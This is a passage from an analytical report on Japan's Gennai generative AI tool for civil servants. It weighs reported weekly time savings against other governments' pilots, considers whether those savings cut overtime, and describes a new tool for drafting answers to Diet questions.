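A smaller pilot in North Carolina produced a lower estimate. *State treasurer shares report on OpenAI pilot program* (North State Journal, 2025) reports that staff of the state treasurer saved between 30 and 60 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or 150 to 300 minutes over five days. North Carolina Central University, rather than the agency itself, did the study.

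### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore is well past the trial stage. More than half of its 150,000 public officers regularly use a chatbot called Pair, according to HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*. Pair is probably the closest foreign equivalent to Gennai, because a government team built it for officials across the public service.

That team publishes quarterly figures. The third-quarter update on Open Government Products' *Pair* page lists 94,559 monthly active users, an estimated saving of 75 minutes per task and a total of 1.51 million hours saved per month. That is about 16 hours a month, or 220 minutes a week, for each active user. At 75 minutes saved per task, the average user would be doing only about 13 tasks a month with Pair.

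The whole estimate therefore depends on the saving of 75 minutes per task. In diaries from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, the average saving per task was similar as reported, at about an hour, but only about 26 minutes after adjustments. At that rate, Singapore's figure would be a little over 75 minutes a week.

The largest reported saving is in Malaysia, where the World Bank and the country's Public Service Department surveyed more than 16,500 officers in all 28 federal ministries in 2025. Based on that survey, The Sun Malaysia reports that civil servants save an average of 2.5 hours a day with AI. That is 750 minutes over five days, or almost a third of a 40-hour week. A saving that large across a civil service should visibly shorten queues or reduce overtime, and it is hard to believe without such evidence.

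### The results in minutes per week

The table multiplies daily figures by five, which assumes that people save the same amount every working day and take no leave.

| Government and tool | Minutes per user per week | Method | Who was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Gennai | 110 | Self-report, midpoints of weekly ranges | 3,078 weekly users who answered |
| UK, Copilot (Government Digital Service) | 130 | Self-report, midpoints of daily ranges | 7,115 trial participants who answered |
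| UK, Copilot (Department for Business and Trade) | About 120 | One-week diaries, minus unused output and extra tasks | 300 licence holders, mostly volunteers, including some non-users |
| UK, Copilot (Department for Work and Pensions) | 95 (50 to 60 before adjusting for interest in AI) | Self-reports from users and non-users compared | Licence holders, mostly keen on AI |
| UK, coding assistants (Markson) | 280 | Average per working day in the trial | Technical staff |
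| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania) | 95 if used one day a week, 475 if used every day | Self-report in an exit survey | Volunteers, on days they used it |
| North Carolina, ChatGPT (North State Journal) | 150 to 300 | University study of a pilot | Staff of one agency |
| Singapore, Pair (Open Government Products) | About 220 | Estimated saving per task times number of tasks | Monthly active users |
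| Malaysia, AI in general (The Sun Malaysia) | 750 | Staff survey | Officers in all federal ministries |

The three UK results for Copilot and the Japanese result are fairly close, which is some reassurance that the Digital Agency's figure is not an outlier. The UK results do not independently confirm it, because all four rely on people's own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade also warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, since each designed its evaluation for its own purposes.

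### Why the figures differ

Some of the gap between Japan and the UK comes from the answer options. The Government Digital Service counted at most five hours saved per person each week, while the Digital Agency counted up to 10. With the British limit, the Japanese average would drop from 110 minutes to about 93. But the Japanese options also missed some small savings, which lowered the average. A British official who saved eight minutes a day, or 40 minutes a week, could tick a range that counted it, while a Japanese official who saved the same amount would have ticked "about the same" and been counted as saving nothing.

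Copilot users also used their tool more often. In the large UK trial, 82% of respondents used it at least several times a week, while 45% of Gennai's weekly users use it three times a week or more. Copilot appears inside the programs where people already write and hold meetings, whereas officials have to open Gennai in a browser and enter their material there. People will use a tool that is always on screen for more small jobs, though not necessarily for more of the long jobs where it saves the most time.

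How an evaluation treats wasted effort can change whether a task shows a saving or a loss. The three UK evaluations of Copilot covered overlapping months but had different results for scheduling meetings. The Government Digital Service found a saving of 9 minutes and the Department for Work and Pensions one of 19, while the diaries showed a loss of 36 minutes per task once unused output and extra tasks were counted against Copilot. The diaries contained only 14 cases of scheduling, so the size of the loss is very uncertain, but a survey with questions only about time saved could not have recorded any loss.

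Gennai users' estimate of the time they saved is no higher than those from the Copilot trials, even though they had much stronger models. The UK Copilot trials and Pennsylvania's pilot had all ended by March 2025, well over a year before the October 2026 survey. One explanation is that model quality is no longer the main limit for everyday drafting and summarising, and that the savings depend more on how often people think to use AI and how much checking they do. But the surveys differ in so many ways that they could hide a real improvement.

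Counting the whole workforce brings the two countries' figures closer. In the Civil Service People Survey, which covers UK civil servants in general, 27% believed that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour a week*. In the October survey, about 26% of all respondents said the same of Gennai. The figures are this close partly by coincidence, because the British question covers any AI tool and the Japanese one only Gennai, and Gennai's users were probably more likely than other officials to answer.

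General questions about productivity are even less useful to governments. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Among those with experience of generative AI, 79% said it had improved their productivity. The respondents came from a paid online panel and most were frontline workers such as teachers and nurses, so they had little in common with officials in Tokyo, though both groups liked using generative AI.

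Only 29% said that AI had increased what was expected of them at work, which led Esnaashari and colleagues to question how transformative AI has been so far. The gains may be too small for managers to notice. Or managers may not know about the gains, and so have no reason to ask for more work. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

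## Does time saved on tasks shorten the working week?

Time saved on tasks can shorten the working week, but research on other workforces suggests that people spend most of it on other work. No official overtime data yet cover the months since the large-scale trial of Gennai began.

An official who finishes a memo an hour early can go home, spend the hour improving the memo, start on something they had no time for before, or take over work from a colleague. Only going home reduces their working hours. Jiji Press reported a 110-minute cut in weekly working hours, which would be accurate only if weekly users had used all the time they saved to go home early.

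Many officials don't have that choice. An official who does no overtime still has to work the standard week of 38 hours and 45 minutes, however quickly they draft. At most, Gennai could help them take leave they would otherwise be too busy to use. Any reduction in working hours would therefore come mostly from less overtime.

### What Gennai's users did with the time

Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives no figures for how people used the time they saved, so the October survey's only evidence on this is a few comments. The clearest case of shorter hours is a respondent who could now combine the job with raising children. For a parent who has to collect a child by six, saving even 20 minutes a day could make a job manageable. But this is one comment from a survey with 3,078 weekly users.

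Others put the time into more thorough analysis or new work, so their total hours hardly changed. The new work included guidelines that one office now writes itself instead of paying a contractor.

One respondent commented that they now spent more time on their work, and was pleased because they could do it to a higher standard. Reporting such an increase lowers the 110-minute average, even though Gennai has done what the agency hoped. Only 0.7% of weekly users reported an increase of an hour or more.

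These comments cannot show how common each use is. The best count comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where 89% of the Copilot users who saved time said they spent it on other work. If Japanese officials are similar, the parent in the survey is an exception.

### When work moves to the people who use AI

Some respondents feared being given the work of colleagues who cannot or will not use AI. In a hypothetical example, two officials, Sato and Tanaka, each have 10 hours of document work a week. With Gennai, Sato finishes in 8. Their manager notices and gives Sato a fifth of Tanaka's work, which would have taken Tanaka 2 hours and takes Sato 1.6. Sato then spends 9.6 hours a week on document work, and Tanaka spends 8.

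| | Hours before Gennai | Hours after the manager moves work |
|---|---|---|
| Sato, who uses Gennai | 10 | 9.6 |
| Tanaka, who does not | 10 | 8 |
| Both | 20 | 17.6 |

The office saves 2.4 hours, but Tanaka's week is two hours shorter and Sato's is only 24 minutes shorter. In a survey like the agency's, Sato could truthfully report saving the full 2.4 hours, because work that would have taken 12 hours took 9.6. The agency did not ask people like Tanaka about time.

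Moving work in this way may make sense for the office, but if people like Sato conclude that working faster gets them more work, they might hide how much time they save or stop looking for new uses of AI. The fear appears in only a few comments, and the press account does not show how often managers have moved work.

The agency's planned training for people who rarely use Gennai could narrow the gap between Sato and Tanaka, but their manager would still have to figure out how to divide the work fairly.

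Work can also shift from one person to another without a manager deciding that it should. When a junior official produces three drafts instead of one, the assistant director has three to read. The time one person saves then becomes extra hours for another, usually someone more senior.

### Two government plans for the same hour

The Digital Agency wants Gennai to make work better and more strategic, as well as faster. In its launch paper, the agency also calls for the government to rethink working practices, processes and organisation from the ground up.

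Personnel officials have a more direct interest in hours. Under the personnel management policy for fiscal 2026, which the prime minister adopted in March, ministries are expected to review their work with the help of generative AI and other digital technology to cut overtime and raise productivity. They are also expected to keep overtime of more than 100 hours a month to a minimum.

AI could both give staff time for strategic thinking and reduce overtime if it saved enough time. The average saving of 22 minutes per working day is too small for both, so a manager who tells staff to use that time for strategic thinking cannot also expect it to reduce overtime.

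### How much overtime officials do

The National Personnel Authority, an independent body that oversees civil servants' pay and conditions, normally limits overtime to 45 hours a month and 360 hours a year. Departments whose workload depends mainly on others, such as the Diet or other ministries, have higher limits of 100 hours in a month, 80 hours a month on average over several months, and 720 hours a year. Ministries may exceed the limits for important and urgent work such as responding to a major disaster.

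The authority's annual report of August 2026, 人事院 (2026), gives the share of staff in these externally driven departments who went over the two monthly limits:

| Limit exceeded | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours in a month | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Average of 80 hours a month | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both shares fell by about a percentage point. In March, the authority's secretary-general told a government council that average annual overtime was also falling, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *女性職員活躍・ワークライフバランス推進協議会（第22回）議事概要* (2026). But about 5,000 or more officials, roughly 2% of regular staff, still worked over 100 hours of overtime in a month. The authority is concerned about this group because overtime at these levels is strongly linked to strokes and heart disease.

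Long overtime is mainly a problem in ministry headquarters, which have most of the externally driven departments. The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which manages personnel policy across the government, surveyed randomly selected staff, and 15.4% of the 62,953 respondents worked in headquarters. The other 84.6% worked in regional offices and similar bodies. In the Gennai survey, 38% of respondents worked in headquarters, so its results overrepresent the people most likely to have overtime to cut.

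An official who does 100 hours of overtime a month works about 62 hours a week. Saving 110 minutes a week adds up to about 8 hours a month. If all of that came off overtime, someone doing 105 hours would drop below the 100-hour limit, but someone doing 120 would still exceed it. This would help people just above the limit, though they would still work very long weeks. Officials with that much overtime may save more than average if they have more drafting to do.

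### No overtime data since the trial began

The latest figures in the authority's report end in March 2025, 14 months before the large-scale trial began. If the authority keeps to the same timetable, it will publish figures for fiscal 2026, the year of the trial, in the summer of 2028. A further fall of one percentage point would not be evidence that Gennai had shortened working hours, because the shares fell by that much before most officials had access to it.

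The authority is working with the Digital Agency and the Cabinet bureau to build a shared system for recording working hours. It plans to finish the basic functions in fiscal 2026 and introduce the system in stages from fiscal 2027. The system should make it much easier for managers to see their staff's hours. But the trial ends in March 2027, so the system will have no record of how long these officials worked before Gennai. Researchers would need the ministries' existing attendance records to find that out.

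Those records may be incomplete. The authority still visits ministries to examine how they manage working time, and follows up individual reports of improper practice. If an official uses Gennai to avoid an hour of overtime that nobody would have recorded, the official works less but the statistics don't change. Stricter recording could also make overtime appear to rise while staff are working less.

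The Cabinet bureau's survey is a rougher measure of how staff are coping. In November and December 2025, 67.5% of respondents said their workplace was easy to work in, almost the same as a year earlier but up from 61.5% in fiscal 2023. Most ministries already had some generative AI by then, though few of their staff had Gennai. The next survey could be a useful comparison because the bureau picks staff at random, which the Digital Agency did not do. But people can find a workplace easier for many reasons, such as more remote work or a better boss.

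### What happened to total hours elsewhere

Most studies of AI at work measure how long a task takes. A few have looked at the whole week, and their results differ.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. This is the study in which AI chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working time. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations, including office clerks, legal professionals and software developers, and answered in late 2023 and 2024. The study used difference-in-differences to compare how hours and pay changed for users and non-users, and for workplaces that did and did not encourage AI use.

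The study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. So at most about a third of the reported saving turned into shorter recorded hours, and possibly none of it. Consistent with this, more than 80% of the workers who saved time said they put it into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

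If Gennai's weekly users took a third of the time they save as shorter hours, they would work about 40 minutes less a week. This figure is only a rough guide to what is plausible. The Danish records probably miss unpaid evening work, where a saving might appear first. Danish employees also tend to work shorter hours than headquarters officials in Tokyo, so they have less overtime to cut. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than the models in Gennai.

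*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom were randomly chosen to get access to Microsoft's Copilot. In the last three months, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did.

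Because the study assigned Copilot at random, it is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce evening work. But its data came from activity in Microsoft's software, so it would not count the hours of an official reading a printed bill at 10 p.m. Another weakness is that most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Time saved on email is also unusually easy to turn into free time, because a person who clears their inbox faster can stop working without asking anyone. Time in meetings did not change, presumably because one person using Copilot cannot shorten a meeting.

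### Evidence of longer or more intense work

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion in *AI and the Extended Workday*. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which people recorded everything they did on one day, and compared occupations by how much AI could affect their tasks. People in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure, both as AI developed over the whole period and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

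Their explanation is that AI makes an hour of work more valuable, which gives employers and workers a reason to add hours. AI can also help employers monitor staff. The effect was larger where competition was strong and workers had little power to keep the gains.

The study measures how exposed occupations are to AI, not whether each person used it, and something else may have changed in those jobs at the same time. It therefore does not show that an individual who starts using AI will work longer. Its data also end with ChatGPT's first full year. The explanation only partly applies to a ministry, which has no competitors to undercut and does not pay officials by output. But superiors and politicians may ask for more once they know that staff can produce it.

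Ranganathan and Ye (2026) saw this kind of pressure develop during an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees, described in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They observed people at work, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company did not require anyone to use AI.

Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and often worked longer without anyone asking them to. Product managers and designers began writing code, for example, and engineers then had to review and correct it. People sent the AI a request during lunch or just before leaving their desks, so breaks became less restful. They also ran several jobs at once, so they constantly had to switch attention and check results.

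The study covers one company in an industry that adopts new technology readily, and interviews cannot show how much the average working week changed. The behaviour is plausible, though, and Gennai's new AI agents could encourage it, because an official who can start a long job with one sentence may well start one at 7 p.m. and wait for the result.

The four studies conflict less than they seem to. Workers with Copilot spent less time on one activity they could control themselves, and some of that saving shortened their evening work. In Denmark, workers mostly spent the small amount of time they saved on other tasks. At the American technology company, keen employees took on more work than the time they saved could cover. Only the diary study suggests longer hours across whole occupations, and it is the least closely linked to actual AI use. For Japanese officials, the most likely result so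 far is a small average cut in overtime, with larger cuts for a minority and longer hours for a few.

### Why ministries may absorb the savings

People in government usually argue that AI has to make up for a shrinking workforce. The national civil service had 269,738 regular staff in July 2025, 1,136 fewer than a year before, according to the Cabinet bureau's staffing statistics. If the amount of work stayed the same, the remaining staff would each have to work about ten minutes more a week to cover it. That is well below even the average of 53 minutes a week saved across all respondents to the Gennai survey.

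The immediate loss of staff is probably smaller than it looks. The health and labour ministry accounted for 905 of the 1,136 staff lost. Part of its fall probably came from the transfer of the National Institute of Infectious Diseases to a new body outside the civil service in April 2025, which moved the work as well as the people. At the current rate, covering for lost staff would take only a small part of the time saved.

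Recruitment is a more serious problem in the longer term. According to an August 2026 briefing from the Cabinet bureau, applications for the main recruitment exams have fallen over some 30 years by about 60% for the career track and 70% for the general track, despite a recent recovery. If ministries cannot fill their posts, they will use whatever time AI saves to keep services running. Hours would then stay the same, but they might have risen without AI. A simple comparison of overtime before and after Gennai would miss that benefit.

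Deadlines set by others are a more immediate obstacle. Among officials in externally driven departments who exceeded the overtime limits in fiscal 2024, the most common reasons were Diet work (20.5%) and budgets and accounting (13.3%). An official who finishes a draft at eight instead of nine may still have to stay until eleven for another ministry to approve it. The survey would count that hour as saved, even though the official's working day was no shorter.

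Standards also rise. Once a director has seen a briefing that compares Japan with five other countries, one that covers only Japan may look incomplete. Each request for more detail is reasonable, but together they can use up all the time saved.

Working hours also depend on habit. At the March council, the authority's secretary-general said that workplaces would have to abandon the idea that long overtime is unavoidable. In an office where people stay because their boss is still there, faster drafting makes little difference to when they leave.

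Pay is another reason, since overtime is part of many officials' income and someone who goes home earlier may earn less. Among officials under 30 who were worried about staying in the civil service, 37.1% mentioned low income and 34.9% the difficulty of balancing work with life outside it. Less overtime would make that balance easier but could lower their income further.

### When savings do cut overtime

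An hour saved is most likely to shorten the day when the official controls their last task and nobody is waiting to give them another. Much routine work in offices that set their own schedules meets these conditions. In those offices, budgets and accounting (16.1%) and personnel and pay (11.1%) were the most common reasons for exceeding overtime limits in fiscal 2024. Such work has a definite end; payroll, for example, is finished once everyone's pay is correct.

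However, a chatbot may not be the best tool for this administrative work. The authority wants to digitise budget and accounting work, simplify the rules on personnel and pay, and improve the systems that handle them. Removing a form saves officials more time than helping them fill it in, and they don't have to check a chatbot's output for invented facts.

The authority's general view is that cutting overtime requires action on workload, workplace culture, management and work processes together. Since fiscal 2025 it has worked directly with offices that have long overtime, and it extended this work to more ministries in fiscal 2026. Gennai would probably reduce overtime most in offices like these, where someone is already asking which tasks could stop. For example, a manager could agree that when AI speeds up the writing of a weekly report, the team will leave earlier that day instead of writing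 another report.

Some planned changes to working conditions would give officials more freedom over when they work. From April 2027, the authority wants ministries to be able to drop the core hours when everyone on flexitime must be present, and it will change the minimum length of a working day. An official who finished early could then leave early, but would have to make up the time on another day because the standard week stays the same. The authority has also recommended seven days a year of unpaid leave, which staff could take by the hour. This leave would shorten their working time but reduce their pay.

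Working hours may soon become a less useful measure for the most senior headquarters staff. The authority is considering exempting officials ranked from director to administrative vice-minister, who also decide how late their staff stay, from fixed hours, as many companies do for executives. It plans to report the details in summer 2027.

A panel of experts on civil servants' work in the age of AI first met on 17 August 2026 and should report around January 2027. Its suggested topics include which tasks AI might take over, what skills officials will need and how ministries should make decisions, but not the length of the working week.

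## Can AI cut the work of preparing answers for parliament?

AI can probably cut the time officials spend finding material and writing first drafts, but it cannot make lawmakers send their questions earlier or get superiors to approve answers sooner. The Digital Agency began testing a tool for this work through Gennai only on 30 October 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how much time it saves.

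Officials usually prepare ministers' answers to Diet committee questions in advance, often overnight. Diet work is the most common reason that departments with externally driven workloads exceed their overtime limits. According to J-CAST ニュース's *片山さつき財務相、国会答弁まもなく2000回 「文書課の方が一生懸命数えてくださった」* (2026), Finance Minister Katayama had given 1,949 answers in the Diet by 20 October, an average of more than five per calendar day over almost a year in the cabinet.

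### From a lawmaker's question to an approved answer

The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs described how ministries divide this work in *国会に関する業務の調査* (2016). The standard procedure today, as set out in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), is much the same:

1. A lawmaker notifies the government of the questions they plan to ask.
2. Officials contact the lawmaker, often in person, to find out what each question is really about.
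3. The ministry's coordinating division lists the questions and assigns each one to a bureau, which passes it to the section that knows the subject.
4. The section looks up past answers and other sources and writes a draft.
5. It agrees the wording with other ministries if the question touches on their work.
6. Superiors approve the draft, and the minister delivers the answer.

In one example from the justice ministry (法務省, 2026), a lawmaker asked for the minister's view on unfilled assistant judge posts for a lower house committee on 14 April. The prepared answer makes three short points: courts need enough staff, the minister will not comment on recruitment because it is a matter for the Supreme Court, and the courts will keep trying to hire suitable people. The reference notes include five years of vacancy figures, a 2025 committee resolution and an earlier minister's answer from 2023.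 Writing the three points probably took less effort than finding the notes and checking the answer against them.

Staff spend some of the time waiting for questions. In the bureau's second survey of 2016, 10 of 17 ministries kept every bureau on standby after 6:15 p.m. if any questions had not arrived, even when none of the ministry's own committees was due to meet the next day. Ministries made two changes that did not require AI. By the bureau's third survey, in 2018, all 17 had a policy of limiting standby to the bureaus likely to be needed, and 16 posted the status of questions on their internal networks.

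### When questions arrive and when drafts are finished

The latest government figures, published in September 2026, cover 26 ministries and agencies from 27 February to 7 April. For each day on which a committee met, the Cabinet bureau recorded when officials could start on the last answer and when they had finished all of them. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the averages for this survey and the five before it:

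| Diet session | Last answer could start | All answers finished | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | 7:54 p.m. | 2:56 a.m. | 7 h 2 min |
| Ordinary session 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:42 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |
| Autumn 2023 | 6:26 p.m. | 1:31 a.m. | 7 h 5 min |
| Ordinary session 2024 | 6:18 p.m. | 12:48 a.m. | 6 h 30 min |
| Ordinary session 2025 | 6:32 p.m. | 1:48 a.m. | 7 h 16 min |
| Special session 2026 | 6:28 p.m. | 1:27 a.m. | 6 h 59 min |

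The largest change came between the first two surveys, when the last start moved 88 minutes earlier and the finish 74 minutes earlier. The surveys covered different sessions with different business, but the comparison suggests that getting questions sooner lets staff go home sooner.

Lawmakers gave notice of their questions at 11:40 a.m. on average in 2026, ten minutes later than the year before. The times vary more than that average suggests. The bureau's 2025 survey, *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果*, counted every question that arrived before 9:30 a.m. on the last working day before the committee as arriving at 9:30. About half had come in at least two days ahead, so the other half must have arrived at around 1:30 p.m. on average to produce the 2025 average of 11:30 a.m.

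Once a question arrives, officials have to talk to the lawmaker and assign it, and a single late question can keep a section at work. In 2026, 101 of 1,585 questions (6.4%) arrived after 6 p.m. on the day before the committee. That was up from about 4% in 2025 and close to the share in autumn 2022, which was about 6% according to *国会業務等の更なる効率化に向けた提言* (2023), a set of proposals by a group of civil servants.

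### The drafting tool

Matsumoto, then the digital minister, announced the plan to an upper house committee on 3 April 2026. He said he wanted to be among the first to use AI for his answers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. Development began the same month, with NTT Docomo Business as the contractor.

Gennai already had an application that searches past Diet answers. With an ordinary keyword search, officials have to try one combination of words after another, according to the Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026). To avoid this, the application takes a question in plain language, generates several search terms and summarises the most relevant exchanges. The new tool also covers the later steps.

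An official enters the lawmaker's question, and the tool breaks it into its main points and suggests what to clarify with the lawmaker. The official adds past answers, briefing notes and other sources to a library, which the tool searches and organises. It then writes a draft, or several alternatives, for the official to edit. Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026) reports that this takes minutes, and that users can choose a style, such as "policy explanation" or "political judgment". Officials can also set guidelines for the draft according to the committee, the post of the person answering and the level of detail.

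For the final checks, the tool suggests follow-up questions the lawmaker might ask and looks for contradictions with the sources and earlier answers. The official can export the result to Word and save it in the library for next time.

The agency recruited 102 officials from 16 ministries, all experienced in this work, to evaluate the tool during development. It also held a three-day workshop in July for 39 younger officials from 15 ministries. About 80% of the evaluators who answered a survey after trying the prototype said they wanted to use it. That is encouraging, since experienced drafters should be able to judge a draft. However, people who apply to evaluate an AI tool are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

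The trial almost certainly began on 30 October. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives that date, citing the agency's own document. So do News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*, which relies on the news agency Kyodo, and Ziegler's *Japans Regierung testet eigene KI in der Parlamentsarbeit* (2026). Only AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026) gives 29 October, and AiSeek's summaries are machine-written.

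### Which steps can AI shorten?

The average of almost seven hours is measured until the ministry has finished every answer, so it presumably includes consultation with other ministries and approval by superiors. The agency's document assigns both tasks to officials. Nihon Jiji Shimbun therefore seems too generous in describing the average as time spent on work that the tool can shorten, namely finding material, drafting and checking for consistency.

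In this invented example, a section receives its last question at 6:28 p.m. and takes seven hours over the answer:

| Step | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding past answers and sources | 60 | 20 |
| Writing the draft | 60 | 20 |
| Checking facts and consistency | 40 | 60 |
| Agreeing the wording with other ministries | 120 | 120 |
| Approval by superiors, including changes | 140 | 140 |
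| Total | 420 | 360 |

The tool cuts the time spent searching and drafting by two thirds, but the official needs longer to check a text they didn't write. The section finishes at 12:28 a.m. instead of 1:28, which is a worthwhile improvement but still a very late night. The gain would be larger in a section where the same two people have to draft eight answers in one evening, because the tool would save time on each answer. It would be smaller if superiors rewrote the AI's drafts more heavily than a colleague's.

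The tool could also help indirectly. If staff have a clearer idea of what the lawmaker wants, they should write fewer drafts that answer the wrong question, and a better first draft may need fewer rounds of changes. But suggested follow-up questions could add work, because each one may prompt staff to prepare another answer and get it approved.

The tool does not affect when questions arrive. In the 2025 survey, 1,081 questions arrived on the day before the committee met, no later than 6 p.m. Of these, 751 were for committees whose date had been fixed at least two days ahead, so the lawmakers could perhaps have sent them sooner. The other 330 were presumably for committees scheduled only the day before, so earlier notice was hardly possible. The civil servants' first proposal in 2023 was that the Diet fix committee dates earlier. They also questioned whether every minister needs to attend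 the budget committee and asked for an end to faxing.

Progress on these points has been slow. A cross-party study group on AI and democracy, in *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), still describes a Diet that depends on phone calls, faxes and huge amounts of printed paper. Of the questions that had arrived by 6 p.m. on the day before the committee in 2025, officials discussed only about 5% with the lawmaker online and 62% in person, which means a trip to the lawmaker's office each time.

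According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the Digital Agency's guiding principle is to redesign processes around AI, because chat tools alone have brought little fundamental improvement. But the drafting tool follows the existing steps in the same order, and the slowest steps may well be ones it doesn't help with.

### The minister's AI-drafted answer

The best-known use of Gennai for a Diet answer predates the drafting tool. In May 2026 Mizuho Umemura, an opposition lawmaker from Sanseito, asked Matsumoto in a plenary session of the upper house how much generative AI was helping officials, and how far they had used it for the answer he was about to give. She added that AI should not make answers formulaic. Matsumoto replied, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai," according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site relying on a 27 May report by the Japanese outlet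 ITmedia.

Matsumoto said it was hard to quantify AI's share of the work. His staff had produced a draft with Gennai and checked its facts, and he had done the final review and approved it. He disagreed that AI would make answers more uniform. He argued that if officials spent less time on the first draft, they would have more time to examine the content and could write more courteous and constructive answers.

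The exchange shows little more than that Gennai could produce a usable draft for a minister. The agency that built Gennai was answering a question about Gennai, so its staff hardly needed to search for material or consult other ministries. Also, the Cabinet bureau's figures on late nights cover committees, not plenary sessions.

Matsumoto's argument is also more about quality than hours. The agency similarly describes the drafting tool as a way to free time for thinking about the purpose of a question and the background to a policy. Time that officials put into better answers will not shorten their working day, although press reports mostly present the tool as a remedy for long hours.

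Digital Today mentions three concerns about using AI this way, without saying who raised them: the accuracy of the output, responsibility for it, and administrative documents that all sound the same.

### Invented facts, repeated positions and responsibility

The agency accepts that the tool may invent facts, so officials must check each draft against the sources before using it, as they must with Gennai's other output. They must also check the wording and whether the draft fits past answers and government policy. This is the right rule, but officials will often have to apply it after midnight, a few hours before a deadline, when people are more likely to skim.

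Outdated facts may be more common than invented ones, and harder to notice. The justice ministry's notes show 169 vacancies for assistant judges in 2024 and 182 in 2025. If nobody had added the new figure to the library, the tool could take 169 from an old answer. Its check for contradictions would miss the error because the draft would match that answer. A newcomer to the post could easily miss it too.

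Umemura's worry about formulaic answers is reasonable, because the tool bases its drafts on past answers and officials can add new ones to the library. But Diet answers were formulaic long before AI. A government is supposed to be consistent, and a minister who declines to comment on judicial appointments has good reason to use the same words each time. Repetition does harm when circumstances have changed and the old position no longer makes sense. A well-written draft that restates the old position could make officials less likely to ask whether it should change.

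The agency says that officials make the policy judgments and settle the content, and that the minister or other person answering is responsible for what they say. It is less clear who will catch mistakes in practice, since the drafter may trust the tool while the superior trusts the drafter. The "political judgment" style is also in tension with the promise not to leave judgment to AI. Officials can rewrite such a draft, but the AI will already have suggested which political considerations to mention, and tired people tend to edit a draft rather than rethink it.

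### The autumn session and the January launch

The agency is testing the prototype on real work during the extraordinary Diet session that opened on 5 October. The session is due to last 69 days, until 12 December, and the trial started 25 days into it. The agency wants to find out whether the tool is effective and easy to use, and how good its drafts are. It plans to revise the tool based on users' comments and launch the full version for the ordinary session that starts in January 2027.

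Results for the whole session therefore cannot appear before mid-December, which leaves only a few weeks to act on them. The survey of evaluators cannot replace those results, because it came before the trial and measured only interest in the tool. The October survey of Gennai users closed six weeks before the trial began, so its estimate of 110 minutes a week does not include the new tool either.

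The Cabinet bureau's next survey of Diet work could show whether ministries finish earlier in 2027, but a half-hour saving from AI could easily go unnoticed. Between the 2024 and 2025 sessions, the average finish moved an hour later, from 12:48 to 1:48 a.m., even though the time when officials could start on the last answer was only 14 minutes later. A quiet session could also make the tool look more effective than it is.
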